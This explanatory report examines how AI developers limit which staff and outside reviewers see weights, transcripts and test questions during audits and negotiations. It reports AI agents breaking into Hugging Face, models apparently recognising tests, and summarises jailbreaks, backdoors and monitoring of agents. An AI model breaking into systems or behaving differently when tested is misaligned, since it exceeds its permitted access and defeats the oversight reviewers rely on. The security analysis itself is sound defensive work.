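# Controlling which staff can access sensitive information during external audits and negotiations at AI developers

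## Who gains access during an external review or a negotiation

Companies that develop large AI models sometimes give outsiders access to their work to test a model before release, check safety claims, establish what went wrong after an accident, or negotiate a deal. An external review is any examination of a developer's models, systems or conduct by outsiders, and a reviewer is the person or organisation that carries it out. During both reviews and negotiations, more people see confidential material, including more of the developer's own staff.

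In the summer of 2026, OpenAI invited three outsiders to its offices to study how its AI agents had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), they spent six days there and worked through about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and reasoning. They could not query the main model behind the attack. OpenAI told them that its own researchers couldn't either, because the company had encrypted the model and closed it to research after the incident. Even before that, only "a small number of OpenAI personnel" had used the model, according to OpenAI's technical report on the incident. For a few weeks, the three visitors probably had a closer view of the model's reasoning than most OpenAI employees did.

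### The people

The developer's own staff are usually the first to gain access. They have to pull the records, set up the accounts, explain how a dataset came about and answer questions, and some of them will see things their ordinary work never shows them. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, spoke with nine OpenAI researchers in some depth, for example. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) suggests that a developer appoint one liaison to handle communication with the reviewer. The paper's aim is to save staff time, but a liaison should also reduce the number of employees who learn what the reviewer is asking.

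Lawyers and executives are the next to gain access. Lawyers draft the contract and check what information is shared outside the company, while executives decide how much to disclose and what to do about the findings. OpenAI's response to the Hugging Face incident involved teams from across the company, who reported regularly to executives, as well as outside counsel and contractors such as the security firm CrowdStrike. People can take part in a response without seeing the raw records, and developers rarely publish how many people saw which records.

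Reviewers bring their own suppliers, including subcontractors and software companies. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, expect a lead auditor to hire specialists in fields such as security and biosafety, and they foresee many subcontractors at the more demanding levels. One of the three reviewers at OpenAI worked for Redwood Research, a separate research group, and was under contract to METR. The three could not read a thousand very long transcripts themselves, so they gave most of the reading to AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, a model supplied by OpenAI, the company under review.

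In a negotiation, the outsiders are a prospective buyer, investor, partner or large customer, and the bankers, accountants and lawyers who advise them. Their interest is commercial, and some may compete with the developer.

### What they may see

Model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, are the most obvious thing to protect because anyone who copies them can run the model. In *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025) note that developers have reason to keep the weights even from some of their own staff, both to protect their commercial interests and because a thief could use the model to cause harm.

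A competitor who learns a developer's training methods and model design can build a similar model more cheaply, even without getting the model itself. Bucknall and colleagues cite an estimate that algorithmic improvements halve the computing power needed for a given performance about every eight months, so a few months' lead in method is worth a good deal of money. Outputs that look harmless can also reveal such details. A language model's last step multiplies an internal list of *h* numbers by a fixed matrix to produce one score for every word or word fragment in its vocabulary. There are far more scores than *h*, but they vary in at most *h* independent directions, however many questions one asks. Someone who collects enough complete lists of scores can count those directions to learn *h*, the width of the model, which the developer may never have disclosed.

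The raw chain of thought is a model's unedited written reasoning. Reviewers want it because it can show whether a model failed at a task or declined to try. Developers often hide it because it can reveal how they trained the model. OpenAI even removed some quantitative detail about the transcripts from METR's published report to protect its intellectual property. Training data is also sensitive because it may contain personal information, and Bucknall and colleagues add that secrecy can shield a developer from copyright claims.

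A reviewer who tests an unreleased model learns what the developer will soon be able to sell and, if the work has a deadline, can make a fair guess at the release date. Reviewers also often ask for a version without the training that makes a model refuse dangerous requests, because they want to know the most it could do. An attacker who obtained that version could use it to carry out a cyberattack.

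Details of security weaknesses are sensitive because attackers can use them. These details include known ways around a model's safeguards and the thresholds at which its filters react. Charnock and colleagues also include the developer's internal rules on which employees may access which systems, so a reviewer who examines how well a company restricts its staff will learn where the restrictions are weak. Incident records combine several of these problems and also contain other companies' secrets. METR left some search terms out of its report because they named outside services that nobody had yet publicly linked to the attack.

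A developer's negotiating position loses its value once the other side learns it. The clearest example is the lowest price the developer would accept, but how badly it needs cash or computing power and whether it is talking to anyone else matter nearly as much.

### Out, back and sideways

Most developers worry about sensitive information reaching reviewers, but reviewers can also pass it on. Charnock and colleagues warn that a reviewer who works for several developers may unintentionally carry unwritten know-how from one to another. Brundage and colleagues count something very similar as a benefit, since auditors who see many companies can spread good safety practice. Both effects come from reviewers remembering what they learned at other companies, and it is hard to see how a contract could let them share safety lessons while keeping them from passing on everything else they remember.

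Information also flows from the reviewer to the developer. The reviewer's test questions, scoring methods and suspicions all become less useful if the developer sees them in advance. Bucknall and colleagues describe this conflict using sets. Let $P_M$ be what the model's owner wants to keep private and $R_E$ what the evaluator requires from the owner; let $P_E$ be what the evaluator wants to keep private and $R_M$ what the owner requires from the evaluator. If $P_M \cap R_E$ is not empty, the evaluator requires something the owner wants to withhold. If $P_E \cap R_M$ is not empty either, each side requires something the other wants to withhold, which they call a mutual privacy problem.

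The second overlap arises because monitoring a reviewer's activity can expose their test questions. A developer has no legitimate need to read the questions, but it does want to know that the reviewer is staying within the agreed limits. Reviewers mostly reach models through an interface that the developer runs, so the developer could log everything they type. Because of this risk, the makers of ARC-AGI, a reasoning test, kept their fully hidden questions away from OpenAI's o3 model and used a "semi-private" set instead. Bucknall and colleagues compare the danger to the Volkswagen scandal, in which cars detected an emissions test from signs such as the position of the steering wheel and changed their behaviour. An AI developer would not need to detect a test, because it usually knows when one is under way and controls the system throughout.

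There is a case for letting the developer see the reviewer's methods. After ARC (now METR) reviewed one of Anthropic's models, Anthropic researchers wrote that they could have helped it find more concerning behaviour had they known its methods. Bucknall and colleagues reply that developers could give most of that help by telling reviewers more about the model, which would keep the reviewer's methods private. This seems right for test questions, but it works less well for interviews and document requests, because employees can tell from what they are asked what the reviewer suspects.

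The set notation treats the developer as a single actor, so it leaves out how information spreads among the developer's own staff. Suppose a reviewer asks for every record of a particular failure. An engineer searches a store that normally only the security team opens, a colleague checks the results for trade secrets, a lawyer reads them, and executives receive a summary. All of these people may learn about the failure before the reviewer receives anything. Information about the reviewer's work can also spread among staff. If the employee who watches a reviewer's tests mentions them to the team training the next model, that team can prepare for them.

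### Principles for limiting access

In security practice, need-to-know is the rule that a person sees information only if their task requires it, and least privilege is the rule that an account can do only what its task requires. The two overlap, but a developer can satisfy one and break the other, for example by giving a reviewer who needs to see a model's answers an account that can also copy its weights. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), a Google-supported paper from the British defence think tank RUSI, lists both among the principles behind its proposed controls. It adds that access should have a time limit, since an intruder could use an account that stays open after it is no longer needed.

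Insider risk is the risk that someone with legitimate access leaks, steals or misuses what they can reach, on purpose or by mistake. Both employees and reviewers who have been given a password pose this risk. An information barrier is a set of rules and technical controls that keeps information from passing between groups in one organisation. It could stop a reviewer's test questions from getting from the staff who support the review to the staff who train models.

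### Three levels of reviewer access

Charnock and colleagues proposed three levels of access for testing dangerous capabilities, partly because the European Union's code of practice for AI developers calls for "appropriate" access without defining the term. Each level includes everything the level below it allows.

| Level | Access to the model | Documentation | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Send prompts and read the outputs | Minimal, such as a list of topics left out of the training data | A reviewer asks an unreleased model to help with a cyberattack and scores the answers |
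| AL2 | Also see the probabilities behind each output and train the model further on chosen examples | Substantial, such as a detailed description of the developer's own tests | A reviewer trains the model on a few hundred examples to see whether a hidden skill appears |
| AL3 | Also inspect the model's internal activity in full | Comprehensive, such as complete internal test reports | A reviewer examines that activity for signs that the model is underperforming on purpose |

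Hurel and colleagues adopted the scale but placed the raw chain of thought at AL2, while Charnock and colleagues place it at AL1, so "AL1 access" may or may not include some of the developer's most closely held text. Hurel and colleagues include full access to the weights in AL3, but Charnock and colleagues point out that a reviewer can do much of the work through an interface while the weights stay on the developer's servers. In January 2026 they described AL3 as experimental and wrote that no outside evaluator had yet tried such deep access on a closed model.

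The scale fits tests of a model better than it fits other reviews. METR's team at OpenAI had raw chains of thought and staff interviews, but it could not send prompts to the main model, and AL1 requires at least that ability.

### Who sets the terms

Brundage and colleagues define an evaluation as any activity that measures or analyses the properties of an AI system or of the organisation that runs it. In practice the word usually means testing a model. The two sides typically sign a one-off contract. The reviewer chooses the tests, but the developer can strongly influence when the work happens, what it covers and what the reviewer may publish. If the arrangement is voluntary, the developer can refuse the reviewer's conditions and withdraw without consequences.

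In an audit, a qualified party systematically examines an organisation's records, technology and claims to establish whether the claims are true or whether the organisation meets a standard. The standard should set the terms of the audit, so that neither side can change them to suit itself. Standards for AI developers are still immature, and much of what an auditor sees depends on what the company agrees to show. Audits also involve more of a company's staff than model tests do. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to have incident reports, meeting notes and decision logs. They also describe four levels of assurance, a separate scale that measures confidence in the findings, and higher levels involve more employees. At the first level, auditors interview key staff about governance. At the second, they interview people across safety, security, policy and product. At the third, they can interview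 anyone relevant and read internal messages about safety and security on an ongoing basis.

In an incident investigation, the questions arise from the event, and most of the evidence is in records that the developer holds. METR's wish list for such work includes complete transcripts, interviews with staff, the ability to run every model involved, and searches of the training data for similar behaviour, according to a summary by the technology news site The Decoder. An investigator's access depends on the company. OpenAI chose the dates that METR could examine, agreed on seven questions with it, and kept the right to remove non-public information from the published report, other than a broad description of the scope and terms.

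A negotiation differs from all three because neither party examines the other on the public's behalf. Both set the terms, both have secrets, and either can leave, so each discloses information in stages and tries to learn more than it reveals. If the talks fail, the two companies may go on competing and use what their staff learned. Companies in merger talks therefore often restrict the most sensitive files to a clean team, a small named group that may not pass them to colleagues who could exploit them.

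## Analyses of the risks, and of how much access a review needs

Developers have disclosed little about how often external reviews lead to leaks, so most advice rests on expert judgement. The most detailed attempt to organise that judgement is a framework that Hurel and colleagues published in May 2026 for RUSI's Secure Access to Frontier AI Taskforce. They ran three online workshops between October and December 2025 on what can go wrong when outsiders evaluate a model, which risks each kind of access carries, and what to do about them. The workshops and individual consultations involved 39 experts, including engineers, evaluators, security specialists and people from AI developers.

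Google, which supported the project, has a stake in the answer because it grants or refuses this kind of access itself. The authors state that their views are not necessarily Google's. They considered only closed models, whose weights the developer does not release, and only reviews by evaluation companies and independent researchers. The framework excludes government regulators and law enforcement, and it mostly leaves out the developer's own staff. The authors name insiders as a main threat for only two of their risk categories, and model theft is not one of them.

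### Seven ways for access to go wrong

Three of the seven categories concern the model itself. In model theft, an attacker gets a working copy, either by copying the weights or by distillation, which is training a second model on many of the first one's answers. In capability reconstruction, the attacker learns enough about the training methods and data to build a similar model. In model manipulation, the attacker changes the model, for example by planting a backdoor, a hidden trigger that makes it misbehave.

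In a safety bypass, or jailbreak, an attacker leaves the model unchanged but gets past its safeguards by wording a request cleverly or hiding instructions in a document that the model reads. Accidental exposure can happen without an attacker. The remaining two categories are credential compromise, in which someone steals a reviewer's password or digital key, and access persistence, in which someone exploits an account left open after the review. Hurel and colleagues treat weaponisation, the use of a model to do real harm, as a possible result of the other risks rather than as an eighth risk.

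The authors acknowledge that the categories overlap. If a thief used a reviewer's stolen password to copy the weights, for example, that would be both credential compromise and model theft. The authors also warn that some of the threats are hypothetical and that their real examples do not necessarily come from external reviews. Most of the examples do not, including the tokens stolen from a sales chatbot and the folder that a contractor left open. The closest to an external review is the leak of Meta's LLaMA model in 2023, after Meta had shared it with approved researchers.

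### Which access carries which risk

The centre of the framework is a matrix that rates each kind of access against each risk. Hurel and colleagues mention six kinds of access in their summary, list seven in an early table, and use eight in the matrix because it separates training data from evaluation data. The table below follows the matrix.

A high rating means that the access is the main way to carry out an attack, which would be much harder without it. A medium rating means that the access makes the attack meaningfully easier, and a low rating means that it contributes little or only indirectly. A dash means that the authors consider the combination not applicable.

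| Kind of access | Model theft | Reconstruction | Manipulation | Safety bypass | Weaponisation | Accidental exposure | Stolen credentials | Lingering access |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Querying the model | Medium | Low | – | High | Medium | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Reading its internals | High | Medium | – | Medium | Medium | High | Medium | – |
| Changing its internals ("write access") | Medium | – | High | High | High | Medium | Medium | High |
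| Configuration, such as standing instructions to the model | – | – | Low | Medium | – | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Training data | – | High | Medium | Low | Medium | High | Medium | – |
| Evaluation data and results | – | Medium | Low | Medium | Low | High | Medium | – |
| Tools and outside systems connected to the model | – | – | – | Medium | – | – | – | High |
| Computing infrastructure | Medium | Low | Medium | Low | Medium | Medium | High | High |

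Write access has four high ratings, more than any other row. Jailbreaking a model affects a single session, but altering its weights changes it for every later user and may leave a backdoor that ordinary tests miss. An attacker with write access can also remove the model's safety training and use the modified model. If the account stays open, the attacker can keep making changes.

The risk from write access depends on which copy of the model the reviewer can change. Reviewers typically want write access for fine-tuning, which means training the model further on examples they choose. A developer can let them do this on an isolated copy and delete it afterwards. This leaves the model that customers use unchanged, but the altered copy is dangerous while it exists.

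Stolen credentials and lingering access matter at every level of access because whoever takes over an account can do whatever its owner could. Over several months, an intruder could use even an account that can only send prompts to collect answers for distillation. Hurel and colleagues therefore recommend careful password management and prompt removal of access for every kind of evaluation. Their matrix doesn't quite match this advice, because it has no rating for stolen credentials in the row for tools and outside systems, even though they say this access includes login tokens. It also has no rating for lingering access to internals that a reviewer can only read. The advice is more convincing than the blanks, since an intruder who finds a forgotten account that can read the weights needs to use it only once.

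The authors call their ratings "merely indicative" and expect others to revise them. They publish one rating for each combination, with no range and no record of how far the experts disagreed. A high rating doesn't mean that an attack is likely. Querying is rated high for safety bypasses because jailbreaking a model requires sending it input, but every customer can do that once the model is on sale. A developer can use the matrix to decide where to look for risks, but can't add up the ratings or convert them into the probability of a leak. Even the authors' own ranking is hard to derive from the ratings. They describe queries and evaluation results as the least risky kinds of access overall, yet each has a high rating and configuration has no high ratings.

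### Controls and who is responsible for them

Hurel and colleagues make the developer alone responsible for technical controls. To prevent theft, it can keep the weights in a secure enclave, a protected part of a computer where the reviewer's code can use them but the reviewer cannot copy them. It can also block exports and put hidden marks in the model's outputs. To prevent reconstruction, it can divide its systems into compartments and give reviewers an interface that does only what their test requires. Isolated fine-tuning and limits on access to the safety training help prevent bypasses, and software that detects outgoing confidential data helps prevent accidental leaks. For accounts, they recommend a second proof of identity, hardware keys, least privilege and automatic expiry. Automatic expiry probably gives the most protection for the effort, because it works even if everyone forgets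 the account.

The developer and the reviewer share most of the procedural controls. They screen and train the people involved, log sessions and check the logs, agree how to store transcripts, and plan what to do if a test turns up something unexpectedly dangerous. When the work ends, they use a checklist to close the accounts. The exception is reconstruction, where the developer alone approves requests on a need-to-know basis and looks for suspicious patterns in the queries.

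The developer and the reviewer are both responsible for the contract. It can protect intellectual property, require the reviewer to destroy data, forbid the reviewer to store outputs in a form suited to distillation, and set an end date for access. The paper also suggests that a reviewer pass a security assessment before getting access, notify the developer of any breach, and report dangerous capabilities within a fixed number of hours. In return, the contract can protect good-faith research from legal action.

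Oddly, the table of controls has no row for model manipulation, the risk most closely tied to write access, although isolated fine-tuning would deal with much of it. The paper also assigns no control to the reviewer alone, though a reviewer surely decides which of its own employees may open a transcript. Some of the controls create new exposure. Session checks can bring back the mutual privacy problem, and whoever reads the logs also gains access.

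None of the controls limits how many people that group may contain.

### Why headcount matters

Suppose that each person with access has a 0.5% chance of leaking something during a review, and that one person's behaviour has no effect on another's. The figure is invented, since no measured rate seems to exist. Call it $p$, so $p = 0.005$. Each person keeps the secret with probability $1-p$, and all $n$ people keep it with probability $(1-p)^n$. The chance of at least one leak is therefore

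$$1-(1-p)^n$$

This gives a chance of a leak of about 2.5% for 5 people, 22% for 50 and 63% for 200. The chance passes 50% at 139 people. In small groups the risk grows almost in proportion to headcount, so cutting a list from twenty people to ten roughly halves it.

The risk also grows with the length of access. If the 0.5% applies to each month of access, five people whose accounts stay open for a year (60 person-months) produce a 26% chance of a leak, which is higher than the chance from 50 people with access for one month. A developer that cuts the list of reviewers but forgets to close their accounts may therefore increase its risk of a leak.

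The calculation assumes that everyone is equally likely to leak, but they aren't. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) suggests that employees may be more likely than auditors to carry unwritten know-how to a competitor, because developers keep trying to recruit each other's researchers. Differences between people can matter more than the number of people with access. If 49 of 50 people each have a 0.1% chance of leaking and one has a 20% chance, the average is still about 0.5%, and the chance of at least one leak is 24%. Removing 40 of the low-risk people reduces that chance only to 21%, while removing the one high-risk person reduces it to under 5%. However, nobody can be sure who that person is, and screening finds only some high-risk people.

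Leaks also aren't independent. People who share a badly configured folder may expose the same files through one mistake, and keeping the team small doesn't prevent that. If the shared system has a 10% chance of failing during the review (again an invented figure), the risk for 5 people rises from 2.5% to about 12%, and for 50 people from 22% to 30%. Reducing the headcount still helps, but much less than under the simple formula.

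Finally, the formula counts all leaks equally, regardless of how much harm they do. An employee who reveals that a review is taking place does far less damage than one who steals the model weights. A developer trying to limit harm needs to know what each person can access, as well as how many people have access.

### When too little access makes a review unsound

Giving reviewers very little access would reduce all these risks, but Casper and colleagues argued against it in January 2024. At the time, outside reviewers of closed models could generally do little more than send prompts and read the answers, which is known as black-box access. Casper and colleagues mainly objected that a model accepts too many possible inputs for anyone to test more than a tiny share, so finding no failures in testing doesn't prove that there are none.

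If a model gives a harmful answer to one in 10,000 prompts, a reviewer who tries 1,000 random prompts has less than a 10% chance of seeing one, by the leak formula. Skilled reviewers choose their prompts deliberately, but then the result depends on what they think to try. A backdoor that responds only to one odd phrase could go undetected through almost any number of questions.

A reviewer with access to a model's internals can search more efficiently for prompts that defeat its safeguards, by calculating how small changes to a prompt would push the model towards a forbidden answer and following those changes until the safeguards fail. Casper and colleagues point out that some of the best attacks on closed models were first developed on open models, whose internals researchers could see. Fine-tuning can bring out abilities that safety training has merely hidden. Reviewers can also look for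 what a model has represented internally. Prompts can produce examples of a model tailoring its answers to users' politics, but there would be stronger evidence that it does not do so if nothing in its internal activity distinguished conservative users from liberal ones. Casper and colleagues concede that such methods are imperfect.

They also want reviewers to have the code, training data, documentation and results of the developer's own tests. Reviewers who know how a developer built a model know better where to look for problems. For example, if the people who rated the model's answers during training all came from one country, reviewers can test for the biases likely to result.

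A reviewer can run almost any analysis through an interface, without being given the weights. Casper and colleagues describe one version in which the reviewer writes and debugs the analysis on a mock model, then submits it to run on the real one. The reviewer could also work at the developer's offices. Under these arrangements, someone who sees the products of the weights and the model's internal signals may still be able to work out the weights. Casper and colleagues therefore suggest letting a developer object to a particular request and having someone else settle the dispute.

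*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) defends black-box access as the minimum for an informative audit, arguing that it yields concrete evidence about the system under review, works for any kind of model, and avoids some of the risks of deeper access. A minimum can still be too little for many purposes, so this conflicts less with arguments for deeper access than it may seem to. The paper is less convincing when it claims that query results are guaranteed to reflect how a system would behave in practice. Some models appear to recognise tests. Charnock and colleagues note that Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, raised this concern about the low deception rates of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. The reviewer may also be querying a different version from the one that customers get.

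### Matching access to the review

Charnock and colleagues suggest AL1 for minor updates and models that pose little risk, and AL2 for a release with a significant jump in capability. They would reserve AL3, the deepest access, for still larger jumps, for cases where the decision to release depends on the reviewer's findings, and for cases where privacy-preserving tools can reliably support it.

Their levels combine access to the model, information about it, and time. More of one doesn't make up for a lack of another. A reviewer with the full training data but only black-box access will still struggle to find a backdoor, and one who has a week to read thousands of pages of documents won't read most of them. Outside evaluators had about a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5, while the EU's code of practice treats 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations.

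Deeper access can save some time, however. To learn how often a model would choose a dangerous answer, a reviewer with black-box access must ask the same question repeatedly and count the dangerous answers. A reviewer who can see the probability of each possible answer can often estimate this directly. A developer in a hurry therefore has a reason to allow more access, although the same probabilities can reveal details of the model's design.

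Charnock and colleagues think that AL2 is "clearly within reach" and unlikely to create significant security risks. This is hard to reconcile with the RUSI matrix, because AL2 includes fine-tuning, which Hurel and colleagues count as write access, the riskiest kind. The assessments probably differ because the matrix rates what an attacker could do with the access, while Charnock and colleagues assume that the developer keeps the weights on its own servers, controls the interface and has a contract with the reviewer. AL2 looks reasonable if those safeguards work; otherwise, the matrix's more pessimistic rating applies.

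Much of the evidence for AL3 comes from open models, where researchers examined the internals and found harmful behaviour that they had missed when questioning the models. It is reasonable to expect the same of closed models, but outside evaluators had not tried such access on one by January 2026, so nobody could say how much more they would find or how much secure access would cost.

### Reviewing a company rather than a model

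Brundage and colleagues ask a broader question about how far outsiders can trust an audit of an entire company. Several of them work for organisations that carry out or promote such audits, so they have an interest in the answer. Their four assurance levels differ in how long the audit takes, how much it costs and what a dishonest company could still hide. They stress that the costs are loose estimates.

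| Assurance level | Length | Estimated cost | Who carries it out | What could still escape notice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A few weeks to a few months | $300,000–$600,000 | One organisation or a small team | Any deliberate concealment |
| 2 | Several months or more | $1 million or more | Accredited organisations, with specialist subcontractors where needed | Undisclosed training runs and sophisticated fraud |
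| 3 | Several years | Several million dollars a year | Several accredited auditors and specialist teams | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself |
| 4 | Continuous | Several million dollars a year | Independent teams, probably with government involvement | Entirely new methods of evasion |

In January 2026, they recommended the first level as a minimum for developers of advanced models and the second as a near-term goal for the leading companies. They judged the third very difficult at best and the fourth infeasible for now.

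They argue that audits should look beyond a single model because of what they call abstraction errors, in which an auditor is right about the part they examined but wrong about the company as a whole. A developer might show auditors its best-behaved product while employees use a riskier version internally. It might protect its public interface well but leave its training systems exposed. Two components may also be safe separately but dangerous when connected. For example, a model that refuses harmful requests in a chat can still do harm once it has tools and hours to work.

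### Fewer people with deeper access

If both arguments are right, a developer should want a few reviewers with extensive access. This works when the question is narrow, because two or three specialists can examine a model's internals or fine-tune an isolated copy. Giving them a better interface doesn't increase the number of people with access. METR's incident investigation at OpenAI is one example, although its three visitors had to leave most of the reading to AI agents.

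It works less well when the question is whether a whole company is safe. In the table, the number of reviewers grows with the level of assurance, from one small team to several independent ones. Brundage and colleagues want this partly because no single team knows enough about biology, computer security, AI and corporate governance. At the highest level, they also want teams that don't depend on one another, so that a company cannot deceive the whole review by misleading one team. Each team also needs employees to answer its questions.

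Dividing the material among reviewers can resolve part of this conflict. Suppose that 50 reviewers work in ten groups of five and each group sees a different secret. With the invented 0.5% figure, the chance that any particular secret leaks is only 2.5%, the same as in a five-person review. The chance that something leaks is still 22%, but an attacker who wants the training methods gets no benefit from a leak of the security records. Brundage and colleagues suggest dividing material this way and showing the most sensitive documents only to part of the team, at the developer's offices. They also suggest using AI to summarise material that is too sensitive to share directly.

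The division brings back the problem of abstraction errors, because no group can see how its part fits with the rest. Brundage and colleagues give a lead auditor the job of seeing how the parts fit together. They also propose embedded auditors, who would work inside the company with at least as much access as an ordinary employee, as inspectors do at large US banks and nuclear power plants. These few people would know more than almost anyone else in the review, so it makes sense to put most of the effort into vetting them. Brundage and colleagues accept that intensive vetting will be hard to extend to many reviews.

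Limiting the number of employees who know about a problem also makes it less likely that someone will report it, which the leak calculation leaves out. An auditor cannot examine what a company hides, so Brundage and colleagues rely partly on whistleblowers, with protected channels and even rewards for reporting. By the same formula, if each employee who knew about a hidden training run had a 5% chance of telling the auditors, the auditors would have a 23% chance of hearing about it if five people knew and a 92% chance if fifty did. A strict need-to-know rule that protects an honest developer from thieves would therefore also help a dishonest one hide things from its auditors. A developer can reduce this conflict by telling all its staff that a review is under way and how to contact the reviewer in confidence, while allowing only a few of them to open the files that the review uses.

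## Written policies at AI developers and at the organisations that review them

In 2024 the American research institute RAND advised AI developers to authorise fewer people to access model weights, and to keep every copy on a few closely monitored systems. Several developers have since published rules on access, as has METR, which reviews developers. These documents show what an organisation has promised but are weaker evidence of what its staff do, so it matters whether anyone outside the organisation has checked that staff follow the rules.

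### Approval by a second person

Anthropic's July 2023 post *Frontier model security* recommended that nobody have permanent access to the most important systems. Anyone who needed access would ask a coworker, give a business reason and receive access for a limited time.

By May 2025, Anthropic required employees who wanted access to its model weights to confirm their identity with a physical security key, explain why they needed access and get a second person's approval. The permission expired automatically. Anthropic said in February 2026 that users of privileged cloud accounts also had to log in again every hour, and that its systems rejected sensitive operations from outside approved networks. An outsider who steals one employee's login therefore also has to deceive or recruit a colleague, and has little time to use the access.

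The second person helps only if they read the request carefully. Most requests are honest, so approval can become a habit. Anthropic has seen this happen when employees review commands proposed by its coding tool, Claude Code. It found their review weak against even simple attempts to make a command look relevant, probably because they so rarely came across a malicious one. People may take more care over requests for model weights, but Anthropic's reports don't give a refusal rate.

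OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, lists approval by several people, encryption and detailed logs among the protections for unreleased weights. It doesn't specify who approves a request or how long access lasts. OpenAI regularly reviews access to the interfaces through which staff reach a model's parameters, but says only that it "may" monitor and log grants of that access.

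Google DeepMind and Meta also have frameworks. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compares them with those of ten other developers and lists measures to prevent unauthorised access to model weights as a common element. However, a commitment to protect weights doesn't specify which employees may read an incident transcript or a reviewer's questions.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a company-wide security effort, begun in April 2026, that reduced the number of people and automated programs with standing access to systems that hold weights or customer data. Some people therefore still had standing access almost three years after Anthropic advised against it in 2023. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that the company was also reducing standing privileges in its research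 systems after the Hugging Face incident. Neither company said how many accounts it had removed or how many remained.

Anthropic applies its ASL-3 safeguards to its more capable models, but doesn't claim that they protect against "sophisticated insiders". It defines these as insiders who have persistent access to systems that process model weights, or who can request temporary access. The definition therefore covers everyone entitled to use the approval system, whatever their technical skill. Anthropic doesn't claim that requiring a second person's approval makes theft hard enough for these insiders, although it does make theft harder.

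Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) recommends a higher standard across the industry for AI that could automate research or dramatically speed it up. Developers of such systems should be able to show that even a malicious employee with the most access could do little to cause a catastrophe. The restrictions would cover contractors and the chief executive. The policy also recommends security close to the fourth of five levels that RAND set out in 2024. Anthropic does not commit to following these recommendations on its own.

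### Limits on outgoing data, and logs

A thief who reaches the weights still has to move them. The weights of a large model take up several terabytes, and Anthropic limits how fast data can leave the systems that hold them. If the weights have size $S$ and data can leave at rate $r$, copying them takes at least $S/r$. With two terabytes and an invented limit of one megabyte per second, this gives

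$$\frac{S}{r} = \frac{2\times10^{12}\ \text{bytes}}{10^{6}\ \text{bytes per second}} = 2\times10^{6}\ \text{seconds}$$

or about 23 days, which gives the security team a good chance to notice. At 100 megabytes per second, the thief would need less than six hours. In May 2025, Anthropic called its limits preliminary and expected to lower them until theft without detection became very difficult. By August 2026, its computing clusters blocked all outgoing traffic by default.

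Limits on transfer speed do little to protect smaller secrets. Two pages about a training method take up only a few kilobytes and would transfer in a fraction of a second, and an employee could also remember them. The same is true of a reviewer's test questions or the lowest price a developer would accept in a deal. Who can see the information matters much more for these secrets.

Logs can show who opened a file, but whoever reads them gains access too, so it helps to have AI do most of the reading. In February 2026, Anthropic reported that for over 90% of its employees, a model checked at least 10% of the code edits and commands that Claude Code made. The model flagged roughly 10,000 items a week. Other models filtered and summarised these, and a researcher reviewed the summaries and about 20 transcripts a week. This system monitors AI rather than staff for misbehaviour, but a developer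 could use a similar one to limit how many people read its access logs.

A few employees had opted out of the monitoring, some because they worked with user data that the monitor could not yet protect well enough. Logging may therefore be weakest around some of the most sensitive material. Anthropic nevertheless plans to gather logs of all critical AI development in one place and use AI to search them for concerning behaviour by people and models. These logs would be very useful to investigators, but also to anyone who stole them.

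### Projects that only named staff may discuss

Restrictions on accounts don't stop colleagues from talking. In July 2025 the Financial Times reported, citing unnamed people close to OpenAI, that the company had tightened its controls on sensitive information and its vetting of staff. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI tightens internal security amid fears of IP theft* (2025) summarises the report and links the changes to fears of corporate espionage. OpenAI believed that the Chinese company DeepSeek had copied its models through distillation.

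City AM's *OpenAI’s security crackdown signals new AI battle* describes "information tenting", OpenAI's practice of separating even senior staff by project. While the company was developing its o1 model, only approved staff could discuss it in shared office areas, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI is reportedly upping security following rumored foreign threats*.

Restricting a project to a list of named people covers conversations as well as files, whereas passwords cannot control what people say. After a leak, the list also shows who knew the secret. A developer could do the same for an external review by listing the employees who are allowed to know what the reviewer has asked.

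However, the evidence for tenting is second-hand and comes from anonymous sources. The security section of OpenAI's framework describes controls on weights, accounts and networks but does not describe project lists, so outsiders have no published rule to check the practice against.

### Published headcounts

In these documents, neither Anthropic nor OpenAI says how many people can access model weights. OpenAI's framework contains no headcounts, and the figures Anthropic publishes are counts of other things.

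| What Anthropic counted | Figure | Date of the document |
|---|---|---|
| Employees who are to receive its final risk reports without redactions | At least 200 | July 2026 |
| Share of employees in security and related roles | 5.2% | May 2025 |
| Product engineers moved temporarily to security, reliability and privacy work | About 150 | August 2026 |

Anthropic's risk reports assess the dangers of its models, and the public versions may leave out details such as training methods. Anthropic promises to share the full text with at least 200 employees, which is unusual because the number is a minimum, and to share a lightly redacted version with everyone who has regular clearance.

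A group that large makes a leak more likely, but employees who have read the full risk report can object if they think Anthropic has made the wrong decision about whether it needs an outside review. Anthropic must obtain one if the report covers a highly capable model and the public version omits so much that readers can't judge the conclusions. Senior officers, the board or the Long-Term Benefit Trust (a body that helps govern the company) decide whether the public version omits that much.

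### Contractors

OpenAI's *Supplier Security Measures* (2025) set out much more specific rules for contractors than its framework does for employees. A supplier must screen everyone who will handle OpenAI's data, bind them to confidentiality and keep a current list of staff with access to the systems involved. When someone leaves or changes jobs, the supplier must cut off their access within one business day. It must also check at least every three months that everyone's permissions are still appropriate.

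The supplier must also link every privileged action in its logs to a named person, hold subcontractors to equally strict rules and report a suspected breach within 48 hours. When the contract ends, it must return or delete OpenAI's data, although backup copies can remain longer. OpenAI may inspect the supplier's records for another year.

These rules would suit an external review well, because a current list of names makes it possible to count the people with access and spot those who no longer need it. But the rules don't limit how many people can be on the list. They may already apply to reviewers OpenAI pays, since the tester is also called a "Supplier" in its testing contracts.

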